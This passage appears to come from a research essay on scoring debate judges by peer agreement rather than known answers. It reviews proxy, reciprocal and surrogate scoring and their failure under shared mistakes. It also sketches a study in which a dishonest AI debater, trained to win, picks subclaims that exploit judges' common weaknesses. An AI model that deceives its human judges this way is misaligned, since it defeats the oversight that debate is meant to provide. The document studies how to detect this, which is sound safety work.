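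In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) score a probability by its squared distance from a stand-in probability, called a proxy. The expected distance is smallest when the report equals the proxy's average, so judges minimize their expected loss by reporting honestly if the proxy is right on average. Their proxy is the mean forecast, made more extreme by doubling its log odds, which exaggerates any error the judges share. For example, when judges give 0.8 to subclaims of which 60% are true, the proxy is 0.94. A calibrated judge who says 0.6 then loses 0.116, while one who says 0.8 like the others loses 0.020.

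In reciprocal scoring, organisers recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into separate teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) argues that if everyone expects the others to research a question carefully, the best way to predict their answers is to research it too. The paper acknowledges that people could instead all settle on the same guess without doing the research. Its safeguards against this include team discussion and choosing people who care about their reputation for rigour.

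Sempere (2022), in *Better scoring rules*, objects that scoring forecasters against another team's forecast resembles a beauty contest in which people bet on which face others will find prettiest. Forecasters predict the mainstream opinion instead of reality, and one who knows something the other team doesn't will score better by leaving it out. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will rarely miss anything. If each member has a 10% chance of finding a fact, a team of 50 misses it only 0.5% of the time. A panel of five debate judges would miss it 59% of the time, so a judge who spots a subtle flaw in study 17 would often score better by ignoring it.

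Researchers have also applied peer prediction to AI systems. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), a language model earns a higher score the more its answer helps other models predict a further participant's answer. The paper reports that this method resists deception by models stronger than the ones supervising them. The paper doesn't settle whether the method would work on human judges who have all read the same persuasive argument.

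### Estimating error rates from agreement

Surrogate scoring can also do without a panel. Liu, Wang and Chen take the probability that a randomly chosen other judge gave and turn it into a yes or no by a random draw. This becomes the reference answer. They then estimate its error rates from how often judges agree. If *t* is the share of subclaims that are true, then

- one reference answer is "yes" with probability *t*(1 − *e*₁) + (1 − *t*)*e*₀
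- two are both "yes" with probability *t*(1 − *e*₁)² + (1 − *t*)*e*₀²
- three are all "yes" with probability *t*(1 − *e*₁)³ + (1 − *t*)*e*₀³.

Organisers can observe the three probabilities on the left and solve for the three unknowns. In the peer prediction example, the probabilities would be 60%, 42% and 31.8%, which fit *t* = 0.6, *e*₁ = 0.2 and *e*₀ = 0.3. The same probabilities would result if only 40% of subclaims were true and judges accepted 30% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones. To choose between the two solutions, organisers have to know whether more than half of the subclaims are true.

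With enough subclaims and judges, this method makes honest reporting each judge's best strategy, whatever the others do, as long as everyone treats all subclaims the same way. If everyone always says "yes", the estimated error rates add up to 1 and nobody gets paid. The method needs at least three judges per subclaim and, like the joint estimation described earlier, assumes each judge is equally reliable on every topic.

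### Comparisons with real outcomes

Researchers have tested several of these methods on questions whose answers they knew. Witkowski and colleagues used 5,728 forecasts by 426 people in the Good Judgment Project. Proxy scores predicted how accurate people would be on other questions almost as well as scores based on real outcomes did. When there are few questions, one surprising event can ruin a good forecaster's outcome-based score, while the proxy score changes less.

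In Karger and colleagues' first study, people randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a third group that had no accuracy incentive. This supports using the method with experienced forecasters who expect one another to be accurate.

Liu, Wang and Chen compared surrogate scores with true scores in 14 datasets. The correlation across people exceeded 0.8 in nine of them. Of the people in the top 10% by surrogate Brier score, 40% were also in the true top 10%. With only four or five forecasts per question, the correlations were weaker, and proxy scores were more often very close to the true ones.

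These results are partly due to favourable conditions. In the seven forecasting datasets, the majority was right on 86% to 96% of questions, so agreement was a good guide to the truth. Even so, surrogate losses were about 20% too low across the 14 datasets, which made people look more accurate than they were.

The earlier paper by Liu and Chen shows where estimates based on agreement can go wrong. It reports the true and estimated error rates for several kinds of question:

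| Questions | True statements rejected: actual, estimated | False statements accepted: actual, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| US state capitals (one of three studies) | 45%, 45% | 22%, 22% |
| Art prices (one of two studies) | 26%, 23% | 67%, 59% |
| General knowledge | 49%, 35% | 45%, 31% |
| Skin lesions | 29%, 13% | 43%, 29% |

The estimates were excellent for state capitals but much too low for general knowledge and skin lesions. Shared mistakes would lower the estimates, since they make people agree more often than their accuracy justifies. On the general-knowledge questions, people's answers were barely related to the truth, but they agreed often enough to seem fairly knowledgeable.

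*Replication Markets* (2020) applied surrogate scoring to forecasts about scientific claims, a task close to judging study 17. The researchers said they could not tell whether the method had found the best experts, because nobody yet knew which claims were true.

### Mistakes that every judge makes

All the methods that score judges against one another have trouble with shared mistakes, which debate is likely to produce. In the earlier example, 60% of subclaims are true. If half of the false ones come with an argument so polished that judges accept them as often as true ones, judges accept 80% of the subclaims that look true and 30% of those that don't. The three agreement rates then match what we would see if 80% of subclaims were true, so the judges' answers can't show that only 60% are.

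The scores favour the wrong judges on the polished false subclaims. A judge who is fooled and says 0.9 gets an average loss of 0.01 instead of the true 0.81, while one who sees the flaw and says 0.1 gets 0.81 instead of 0.01. If organisers use these scores to set pay or decide whom to keep, they will gradually lose the judges who see such flaws, whom they need most.

Liu, Wang and Chen note that if people share some other information on which they could coordinate, no method can guarantee honest reports without access to the truth. This limit applies to debate judges, who share a whole transcript, and more data can't remove it.

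Varied judges and independent evidence make pooled answers more accurate and shared mistakes less common. But most people share some weaknesses, such as trusting a fluent explanation, and a debater can learn to exploit them. Even holding a separate debate on the same subclaim for each judge wouldn't help much against a trained debater who finds the same weakness every time.

Checking some answers is the best way to detect errors that the judges share. In the example, verifying a random sample of 100 subclaims would show that about 60% are true, well below the 80% that the judges' agreement implies. Rare flaws are harder to catch. If all the judges miss a flaw that affects 2% of subclaims, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing no affected subclaims. Organisers are more likely to catch such flaws if they sample from the subclaims that trained debaters bring to judges.

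Organisers who have some verified answers may not need peer scores. Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown argued in 2016 that when some true answers are available, adding peer prediction makes the incentives worse. Peer scores might still help organisers decide which subclaims to verify first. As Dai pointed out, a flaw that experts also miss will still pass every check.

### A study with hidden answers

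Researchers could test both the judges and the scoring methods on subclaims whose answers they know but keep hidden. Suitable material includes mathematical proofs that a computer can check, changes to programs that have thorough tests, and claims about drug trials for which the researchers hold the patient records. Judges should have less time and expertise than the people who settled the answers, to imitate the gap that debate is meant to bridge.

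The study might use 360 separate arguments, half of them for false conclusions. Researchers would draw one subclaim from each argument at random, and a dishonest AI debater, already trained to win before similar judges, would pick another from the same argument. Six judges would rate each subclaim, and no judge would see two subclaims from the same argument. With 108 judges, each would judge 40 debates, which would take ten hours at 15 minutes per debate.

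Each judge reads the subclaim and the page it rests on, states a probability, reads a debate about the subclaim, and states a second probability. Half of the judges see the subclaim in reversed wording. Nobody learns any answers until the end, so that judges don't change their habits partway through.

Before collecting any data, the researchers would publish their measures:

- The main measure is overconfidence after the debate on the subclaims the debater picked, minus overconfidence on the random ones.
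- For each set, they report how the debate changed calibration error and resolution, and they give average probabilities separately for true and false subclaims, because the debater's choices will change the base rate.
- Among subclaims that judges rate at 95% or higher, they count how many are true.
- They calculate surrogate and proxy scores before unsealing the answers, then compare the average of each with the score it is meant to estimate.

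If judges are right about 65% of the time, 360 arguments give about an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference on the main measure, even if all six judges of a subclaim always agree. The last measure tests the scoring methods where they are most likely to fail. If surrogate losses are accurate on the random subclaims but far too low on the ones the debater picked, the debater has found mistakes that judges share. In that case, organisers should not use those scores to pay judges or weight their answers.
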